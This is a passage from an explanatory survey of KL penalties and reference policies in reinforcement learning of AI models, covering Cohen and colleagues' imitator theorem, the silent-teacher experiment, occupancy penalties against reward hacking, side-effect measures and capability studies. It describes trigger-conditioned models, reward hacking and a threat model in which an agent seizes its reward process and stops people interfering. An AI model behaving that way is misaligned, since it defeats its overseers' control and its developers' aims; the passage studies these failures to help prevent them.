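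Researchers can also build models that behave differently when the input contains a trigger. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built one in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 40 to 63 percent, but lowered its accuracy on identical questions with another label from 40 percent to zero.

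### Close to the imitator, far from the person

If a developer could limit divergence in every situation the system would ever meet, the policy would always stay close to the reference policy. But a language model's reference policy descends from a base model that learned to predict human text, and people trust it because it resembles the humans who wrote that text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to whoever it imitates.

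Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Two towns that are each a mile from a third can't be more than two miles apart, but KL divergence has no such limit. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a file without asking, and an imitator does so once in 200 times. The divergence D(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

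Training an imitator on a person's behavior reduces D(person‖imitator). This divergence is an average over what the person does, so it barely increases if the imitator gives a small probability to something the person never does. Safety depends instead on D(policy‖person), which is an average over what the new policy does.

### Why an open-minded imitator leaves room

The central theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that enough data would make the imitator's mistakes too rare to matter. It concerns an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more at first. As data arrive, hypotheses that predict well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses'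 predictions. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose one program has predicted the person perfectly so far, and a second is identical except for an added instruction to say nothing more once a volcano erupts nearby. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Until a volcano erupts, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio. When one does erupt, the imitator still assigns some probability to permanent silence, though the person would never react that way.

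An optimizer that benefits from silence can exploit this. If the first program holds nearly all the weight, the imitator gives permanent silence a probability of at least about one in a million. An optimizer that makes silence certain therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 13.9 nats, however long the silence lasts. Once the silence has begun, the imitator assigns a rising probability to more of it, so continuing adds little divergence.

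Theorem 1 generalizes this example from silence to any goal. Let E be an event that happens for the first time after history h, and let U be the utility function that the optimizer pursues, with values between 0 and 1. For any target v below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds the target while its divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, satisfies

D(policy‖imitator) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × P(h)) bits.

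K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, P(h) is the probability the imitator's model assigned to the history, and d is a constant for the code that combines the parts. One bit is 0.69 nats. The limit holds whatever the agent observes afterwards.

The proof modifies every program in the imitator's collection at once. Each modified program runs as before until E happens, then searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and follows it. The last term in the bound is the length of the description of the number that determines when this search stops. A convenient choice of v can make that number simple, perhaps with some loss of utility.

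If the added code takes Δ bits, each modified program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two versions make the same predictions until E, so the earlier data doesn't change this ratio. Together, the modified programs therefore have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E occurs. This means the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

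The bound has no term for the amount of training data or the person's character. Extra data help only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and they do so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step one billion, for example, is an event with a very short description. An agent whose goal isn't urgent could copy the imitator until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

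### How much does the theorem threaten?

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. It also measures utility by the imitator's own predictions about the world. And because it concerns high reward, it implies harm only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues find this plausible for an advanced agent in the real world, which might get the most reward by taking control of the process that delivers it and stopping people from interfering.

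The size of the bound matters too. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small because it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 200 bytes of code is 1,600 bits, or about 1,100 nats, far more than the 10- or 20-nat budgets in their experiment. The worry is greater for an agent that runs for a long time, because even 0.041 nats per token, the figure from the earlier file-deletion example, would add up to 1,100 nats in about 27,000 tokens.

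Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.01, an action that the reference policy never takes can reach a probability of 1 percent, whereas any finite KL limit keeps that probability at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed utility function become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

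### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice, using Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Mixtral served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's lines in a conversation, while the trained policy wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received that rating as its reward.

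A fixed per-token KL penalty was hard to tune. When a policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also prevented the policy from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total KL could not exceed a set limit over a 256-token conversation, and trained versions with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and blank exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used most of the nats it needed in the first few turns, and maintaining the mutual silence after that took few more. With 10 nats, it could bring about the silence only some of the time.

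A divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the policy was farther from human teachers than from the model that imitated them. Nobody measured the human rate, so their view is an informed guess.

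GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. It judged the 20-nat teacher better than the base model in 11.3 percent of pairs, and the 10-nat teacher better than the base model in 15.3 percent. It judged the 20-nat teacher's behavior more complex or unpredictable than the base model's in only 4 percent of pairs.

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budget the same, which halved the average per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although each reply should have looked more normal if the policy had spread its changes evenly. A single early switch can affect everything that follows, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the amount per token.

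The experiment tests only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and no unprecedented event set off the change. Silence is also simple in its own right, whereas the theorem relies on a short program being able to search for a high-reward policy. The researchers did confirm that an optimizer can push a text predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, with only a small KL divergence. The harm was mild, since the worst they say of the silence is that it would probably seem condescending. They also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because it had earned much less reward, so the results describe policies that were optimized successfully.

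### Overconfident imitators

Real imitators can also err in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies were neural networks trained to copy experts. For each state, the network predicted a bell curve over possible actions. Far from the experts' examples, where the network should have been least certain, the curve narrowed to almost no width. A KL penalty against such a narrow curve severely punishes even slight departures, so it pulls the new policy toward the network's bad guesses in states the experts never visited.

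Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and the robots learned much better. But Cohen and colleagues argue that greater uncertainty in unfamiliar states also lets an optimizer misbehave. A reference policy can force a system to repeat mistakes if it is narrow, or permit actions the expert would never take if it is broad. Breadth is the more relevant problem for language models because they normally give every token some probability, though they may also be overconfident in places.

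### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, so it is less likely to act on its own when they disagree. Suppose three hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 1 to braking, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0 to swerving. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.6 and never swerves. It asks a human for help the remaining 40% of the time.

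As long as the true description of the person stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The imitator also gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. The paper proposes replacing the older rule in its title, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

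The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the cutoff for plausibility, α, is below δ times the true description's initial weight. A program that describes a person is presumably very long, so this weight would be tiny. The set would then have to include a vast number of hypotheses, and they could disagree about almost anything new.

That would mean many requests for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the help probabilities, added up over all time, have a finite sum, so the probability eventually falls toward zero. But it could still be, for example, t^−0.4 at step t. At the millionth step the agent would then ask for help only 0.4 percent of the time, after about 6,600 requests, and the total would grow without limit.

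The method also can't be computed exactly, and nobody knows how to approximate it well. Checking for disagreement among several models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that a system tied to human behavior may not be able to do everything a superhuman system could.

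Nobody seems to have independently tested their result on a newer model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a later proposal, which is also theoretical. Real rewards in its setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, a new scheme offers little extra gain and, as far as the agent can tell, might bring a huge loss. A safe mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold.

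Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks toward zero over time. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers an event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has triggered it. The second result guards against simple new strategies of the kind that, by Theorem 1, add little to the measured distance in behavior, but many harms that people care about may have no simple description.

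## Do small differences in action stay small over a long task?

A policy can stay close to a trustworthy reference policy in every situation and still bring about very different results, because small differences add up over a long task. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps and at each step might do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The chance per step is 0.0001 under the reference policy, and training raises it to 0.001. The divergence between the two policies is only about 0.0014 nats per step, but the chance that the agent deletes the database at some point in the task rises from 9.5 percent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) to 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

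Tests of single steps could easily miss this. In a test of 1,000 separately sampled steps, the new policy would delete the database about once on average, and more than a third of such tests would show no deletion.

### Limits on a whole episode

The divergences at each step add up to the divergence over the whole episode:

D(episode) = Σₜ E_new[D(new‖reference) at step t].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Both policies face the same environment, so the probabilities of its responses cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. If the two policies behave alike once the database is gone, only the steps up to the deletion add to the divergence. The new policy takes about 632 of these steps on average, which gives a total divergence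 of 0.89 nats.

The divergence for any single fact about an episode, such as whether the database survived, can't exceed the divergence for the whole episode. The divergence between a 9.5 percent chance of deletion and a 63 percent chance is 0.87 nats, just under the total. Limiting the divergence for the whole episode therefore limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. A limit of 0.1 nats, for example, would keep the chance of deletion to at most about 25 percent.

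A limit on the average divergence per step doesn't ensure this unless the number of steps is also fixed. At 0.0014 nats per step, about 9,850 steps add up to 13.8 nats, which is enough to guarantee an event that occurs in one episode in a million under the reference policy. The policy could also concentrate its divergence in one step. Over 1,000 steps, the same average allows a single divergence of 1.4 nats, which could raise the chance of deletion at a chosen step from 0.01 percent to about 21 percent.

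Neither kind of limit depends on how bad an outcome is. The 25 percent ceiling is the same whether the agent deletes a scratch file or a hospital's records. If harm is heavy-tailed, average harm can grow without bound even when the probabilities barely change.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

To predict how a change in policy will affect the total reward, researchers start from an identity that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* credits to Kakade and Langford (2002), often called the performance difference lemma:

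η(new) = η(old) + E_new[Σₜ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here η is a policy's expected total reward and γ is the discount factor. The advantage A_old(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy from s onward. The average is hard to estimate because it covers the states the new policy visits, and developers usually have data only from the old policy.

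If the two policies visit similar states, developers can use the old policy's states instead. In the database example, if an episode scores 1 when the database survives and 0 when it doesn't, the average score falls by 0.54, from 0.905 to 0.368. Using the old policy's states, developers would predict a drop of 0.81. The prediction is too large because it ignores how often the new policy has already deleted the database and so can't delete it again.

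Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose an imitator errs on only one step in 1,000 as long as it stays in states the expert visits. If it can recover from each error at once, it makes an average of 0.1 wrong moves in a 100-step task. If its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where every later move is also wrong, the average is 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that to about 19, almost four times as many. Ross and Bagnell established this quadratic growth for imitation learning in 2010. It occurs because a longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake and leaves more steps after it that can go wrong.

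The same reasoning explains the horizon term in the main theorem of *Trust Region Policy Optimization*:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

L(new) is the reward predicted from the old policy's states, ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' choices in any state. With a discount factor of γ, an agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The bound contains the square of this number because the new policy might depart from the old one at any of these steps, and each departure can affect the steps after it. If α = 0.01 and ε = 1, the predicted reward could be too high by about 4 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.999, the agent looks ten times further ahead and the prediction could be too high by about 400.

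Kakade and Langford had already proved a similar bound for policies that mix the old policy with an alternative in fixed proportions, and the 2015 paper extended it to any two policies. The guarantee applies to whatever reward the developers use in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy for their real aims, improving it is not guaranteed to advance those aims.

For language models, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of the bound in which the number of tokens, T, replaces 1/(1 − γ). The resulting bounds are very loose. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 4,096-token answer with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in this case, although the reward can't exceed 1.

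Li and colleagues prove tighter bounds, including one that grows in proportion to T^1.5 and another in proportion to T. For the same answer, the first allows an error of 35, and the second allows 8.2 if the divergence over the whole answer is only 0.01 nats. Both errors exceed the maximum reward, so the bounds still guarantee nothing in this case. The largest divergence at any token would have to be about 35 times smaller to bring the T^1.5 bound below 1.

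Worst-case bounds are sometimes closer to the actual error. In the database example, the classical bound is 1.6 and the actual error is about 0.28.

All the bounds in Li and colleagues depend on the largest divergence at any token. A small total divergence doesn't limit this maximum, because a large jump in a rare context adds almost nothing to the total. Such jumps can happen by accident, because developers often generate answers with one program and train on them with another. In models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference between the programs can change which subnetworks are used, and a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program might have a probability of 0.001 in the other. The proposed remedy is to leave an entire answer out of training if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

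### Environments that amplify small errors

Total variation distance measures how often two policies choose different actions, not how different the actions are. A robot that always turns its wheel by 10 degrees and one that always turns it by 10.001 degrees never choose the same action, so the distance between them is at its maximum and the bounds are useless. How far apart two such policies end up depends on whether the environment shrinks small differences or amplifies them.

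In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) use chaos theory to analyze whether small differences in action stay small. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearby trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. In one of their examples, the state is a single number between −1 and 1, the policy multiplies it by a constant at every step, and the penalty at each step is the state's distance from zero.

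Suppose the constant is 1.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the state starts at zero, where it would stay forever at no cost. If the first action is off by one millionth, the error grows by 10 percent a step and reaches the edge after about 145 steps. The total cost is about 26, out of a maximum of about 100. Reducing the first error to one trillionth still leaves a total cost of about 6. But if the constant were 0.9, an error of one millionth would shrink toward zero, and the total cost would be less than 0.00001.

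Wang and colleagues show that when λ is greater than −ln γ, the total cost can be so jagged that it has no gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Their theorems assume the task never ends. If a task has a fixed length and the environment responds smoothly, the gradient always exists, though it may be extremely large. In the example, an error grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

Experiments have found similar sensitivity. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied continuous control, in which an agent chooses quantities such as forces rather than picking an action from a list. They found that popular algorithms pass through regions where a single update to the policy's weights can lead to a wide range of returns. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, a 2023 study of imitation learning, found good and bad policies very close together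 along the directions in which training moves the weights. The reward changed sharply between them, while the imitation error that training was reducing varied by less than 1 percent of its range.

These results come from control tasks and don't measure how sensitive a language model's work with files or websites would be to small differences in action. Much of that work tolerates small errors, because an agent that mistypes a command can usually try again, but deletions, payments and published messages are harder to undo.

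### Penalizing the states a policy visits

If similar actions don't reliably lead to similar results, developers could instead penalize changes in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there (its occupancy measure). In the database example, the database is gone for an average of 4.8 percent of the task under the reference policy and 36.8 percent under the new one. The KL divergence between those shares is 0.49 nats, about 350 times the divergence in actions at a single step.

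Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in five environments, including the simulated diabetes patient described earlier. An occupancy measure is too complex to compare directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The better this network could tell them apart, the larger the penalty. For each type of penalty, the table gives the median true reward of five runs (higher is better) at the penalty strength that worked best.

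| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
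| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In glucose control, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but brought no improvement over the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. Action penalties did help in traffic and in chat, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" score. In the pandemic simulator, no penalty came close to matching training on the true reward, which suggests that the best policies there were far from the reference policy.

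The researchers used the true reward, which developers wouldn't normally have, to choose the best penalty strengths. This is less of a problem for occupancy penalties, which worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties. However, occupancy penalties were not always reliable. A KL penalty on the states visited in traffic gave a median of −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

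### What the occupancy theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.1 in Laidlaw and colleagues explains why an occupancy penalty can work. It has two conditions. The proxy reward and the true reward must have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and the new policy must never visit a state or take an action there that the reference policy never would. Then

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

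Each gain is the rise in average reward over the reference policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ_new/μ_ref under the new policy, minus one, where μ is the occupancy measure.

The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If we measure the proxy in units of its own standard deviation, the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing how often a policy visits each state can shift the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². If the proxy rises by more than √(1 − r²) × √χ², the remainder can't account for the whole rise, so the true reward must have risen too.

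Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The remainder can then explain a proxy gain of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, the true reward might have fallen.

Chi-squared divergence limits rare events much more tightly than KL divergence does. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5 percent, while under a chi-squared limit of 1 it can rise only to about 0.1 percent. The chi-squared guarantee also holds when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, as long as the reward's variance is finite.

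The theorem protects against reward hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards, but no policy raises the guaranteed gain above zero. Because of the second condition, the theorem also gives no guarantee when the only way to do better is to reach a state the reference policy never visits. Designers who don't know the true reward also have to estimate the correlation r.

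### Why action penalties work better for chat

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action choices can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Their counterexample includes a good state and a bad state from which the agent can't return. The proxy reward ranks the bad state above the good one, but it is right often enough elsewhere to correlate with the true reward.

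In an example with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the new policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is only 0.0039 nats at each step in the good state, but the discounted share of time spent in the bad state rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the shift is the same, but the divergence per step is only about 0.0004 nats. For a long enough horizon, any fixed penalty on the average divergence per step becomes too weak to prevent this shift.

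This is consistent with the chain rule. In both versions, the total divergence over an episode that starts in the good state is about 0.2 nats, so the change would still count toward a limit on the total. But a total has the opposite fault of counting every changed action, including those that make no difference to where the policy ends up. Laidlaw and colleagues tested action penalties at a range of strengths in glucose control and pandemic control, and none clearly improved on the reference policy.

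Chat avoids the problem because a partial answer records every token the model chose. If we treat each token as an action, only one sequence of actions leads to each state, and each action has only one possible result. Under these two conditions, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token. An agent that uses tools usually meets neither condition. Many sequences of commands can leave a disk in the same state, and a website may respond differently to the same request.

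### Can one penalty block hacks and still allow progress?

A penalty on divergence from the reference policy has to be strong enough to make reward hacking unattractive and weak enough to let the policy improve. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 0, a good policy earns 2 at a divergence of 1, and a hacking policy earns 10 at a divergence of 3. After the penalty is subtracted, the good policy scores higher than the reference policy only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 2, and higher than the hacking policy only if it is above 4, so no single value works. If the good policy were farther from the reference policy than the hacking policy is, no value could make it score higher than the hacking policy.

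Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested occupancy penalties in four gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. For each of ten random seeds, they trained one policy on the true reward and another on a hackable reward. The reference was a "frozen" policy, which had stopped training after learning in a version without the hack. They then checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which such a strength existed. A softmax policy chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, and the other kind usually takes the action with the highest estimate but acts at random 5 percent of the time.

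| Gridworld | Softmax policy, either divergence | Mostly best action, chi-squared | Mostly best action, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks appear worth ten times as much as diamonds. No penalty strength worked there for any seed. The chi-squared tests used the square root of the divergence, as Theorem 5.1 does.

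The test is limited because Opryshko and colleagues only scored policies they had already trained, and did not train any with the penalty. Training with it might have found a fourth policy that improved on the frozen one without hacking, even if it fell short of the best. That would be enough for the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which concerns improvement over the reference policy, not the best possible result. In their own tomato-watering experiment, training with an occupancy penalty worked very well. But that experiment started from a different reference policy, and the gridworld results suggest that success depends heavily on how close the reference policy is to a good one.

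Opryshko and colleagues are also promoting a rival method. Each time the agent has a surprising experience, the method simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse policy, judged by the agent's current estimates. The method performed as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, without limiting distance from a reference policy. It needs initial data free of hacking. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, it also needed a model of the environment that was unaffected by this illusion.

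### Measuring side effects

An occupancy penalty does not distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from disastrous ones. Measures of side effects are instead meant to capture what an action does to the world. Laidlaw and colleagues call this approach impact regularization and list it among the alternatives to their own.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Suppose an agent could reach 100 states, and the database exists in 50 of them. Moving the database to another folder leaves all 100 within reach, because the agent can move it back. Deleting the only copy puts 50 out of reach. In the simplest version, the penalty is the share of states lost, which is zero for moving the database and one half for deleting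 it. A KL penalty would be the same for both actions if they were equally rare under the reference policy.

Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner and colleagues, penalizes an action for raising or lowering the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Deleting the database would reduce the agent's ability to achieve goals that depend on it, while giving itself administrator access would increase its ability to achieve many goals, so the method would penalize both.

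Unlike distances between policies, these measures give a scale for outcomes, but someone has to choose the baseline and the states or goals that count. The agent also needs a way to predict what its actions will do. Relative reachability can miss serious harm that is reversible. In the traffic simulator, the cars stuck on the on-ramps could start moving again at any time, so the agent might receive almost no penalty for holding them there for hours.

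## Does reinforcement learning take models beyond what the base model could do?

Penalties and caps are meant to keep a policy near its starting point. Some researchers think it mostly stays there anyway, because the model learns only from answers it has produced itself. On this view, training makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, but cannot add abilities the base model lacked.

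This argument runs together two things, capability and behavior. A capability is something a model can do at least occasionally, while its behavior is what it usually does. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards, its behavior has changed enormously, but it arguably has no new capability. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is s, its expected score on that problem is

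pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability s = 0.001 of solving a problem in one attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1 percent, and its pass@1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, is about 63 percent. Pass@1 describes the model's behavior, and pass@k with a large k is the usual measure of its capability.

### More reliable answers to fewer problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds no capabilities. It compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then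 overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

The average can rise while coverage falls because training may make a model more reliable on easier problems but unable to solve harder ones. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

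A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved. The original model had given at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of software tests. For two competition problems, the researchers also calculated how likely the original model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these were among the kinds of answer the original model already tended to give.

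Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small KL penalty for straying from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. A model trained on a stronger model's answers (distillation) did solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation also uses small gradient steps, so the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to come from a model learning only from its own answers, not from small steps alone.

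### Which problems do models gain and lose?

Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs. ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't tie the model to its original starting point. Liu and colleagues reported that this expanded what a 1.5-billion-weight model could solve. Four of them also worked on a later study that is more skeptical, by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*

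Wu's team gave each model up to 8,192 attempts at a problem and recorded which problems it solved before and after training. The tests covered mathematics, science, factual questions, logic and programming, but the OLMo comparison used only mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
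| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the net losses for the two 14-billion-weight models were only 15 and 7 problems out of 2,950. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of failing it 8,192 times in a row, so some problems would count as gained or lost by chance even without any training.

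ProRL did best on the kinds of puzzles it had trained on. In one kind, the solver must color 20 points so that no two linked points share a color. The original model solved 90 percent of these puzzles when given 4,096 attempts at each, but its first-attempt success rate rounded to zero. ProRL's was 88 percent, which looks like a new ability by the usual standard. If the puzzles were all equally hard, the original model would have succeeded about once in 1,800 attempts, and raising that rate to 88 percent requires a divergence of only about 6.2 nats.

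On two other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of the original model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On one of them, boxnet, ProRL solved 49 percent with 16,384 attempts, and the original model solved 35 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already perform unreliably, or to write answers in the format the checker required. They had corrected many of the original model's formatting errors before scoring it, which should have reduced the second effect.

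The losses are harder to explain by reweighting. With a reward of 0 or 1, the penalized optimum never makes a correct answer less likely, and Wu and colleagues prove that it therefore can't lower the expected pass@k for any k. Real training must depart from that optimum to produce the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers at a time, more than 99 percent of those groups of eight contain no correct answer, and the model can settle on a wrong approach before it finds the right one.

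Supervised training from the same starting point did not cause the net loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 63 percent of the Minerva problems, compared with 55 percent after reinforcement learning and 67 percent after supervised training.

### How rare is too rare?

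Reweighting can't produce an answer that had zero probability, but in principle the base model can produce any text. A language model converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite sequence of tokens.

Taken literally, the claim that training never leaves the base model's range is always true, and so uninformative. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The probability of drawing a specific 1,000-token answer at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. It is more useful to ask how improbable an answer was before training. Making an answer certain takes an increase in log-probability of about 7.5 nats if the base model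 gives it once in 1,800 attempts, and about 11,500 nats if it is as improbable as the randomly drawn answer.

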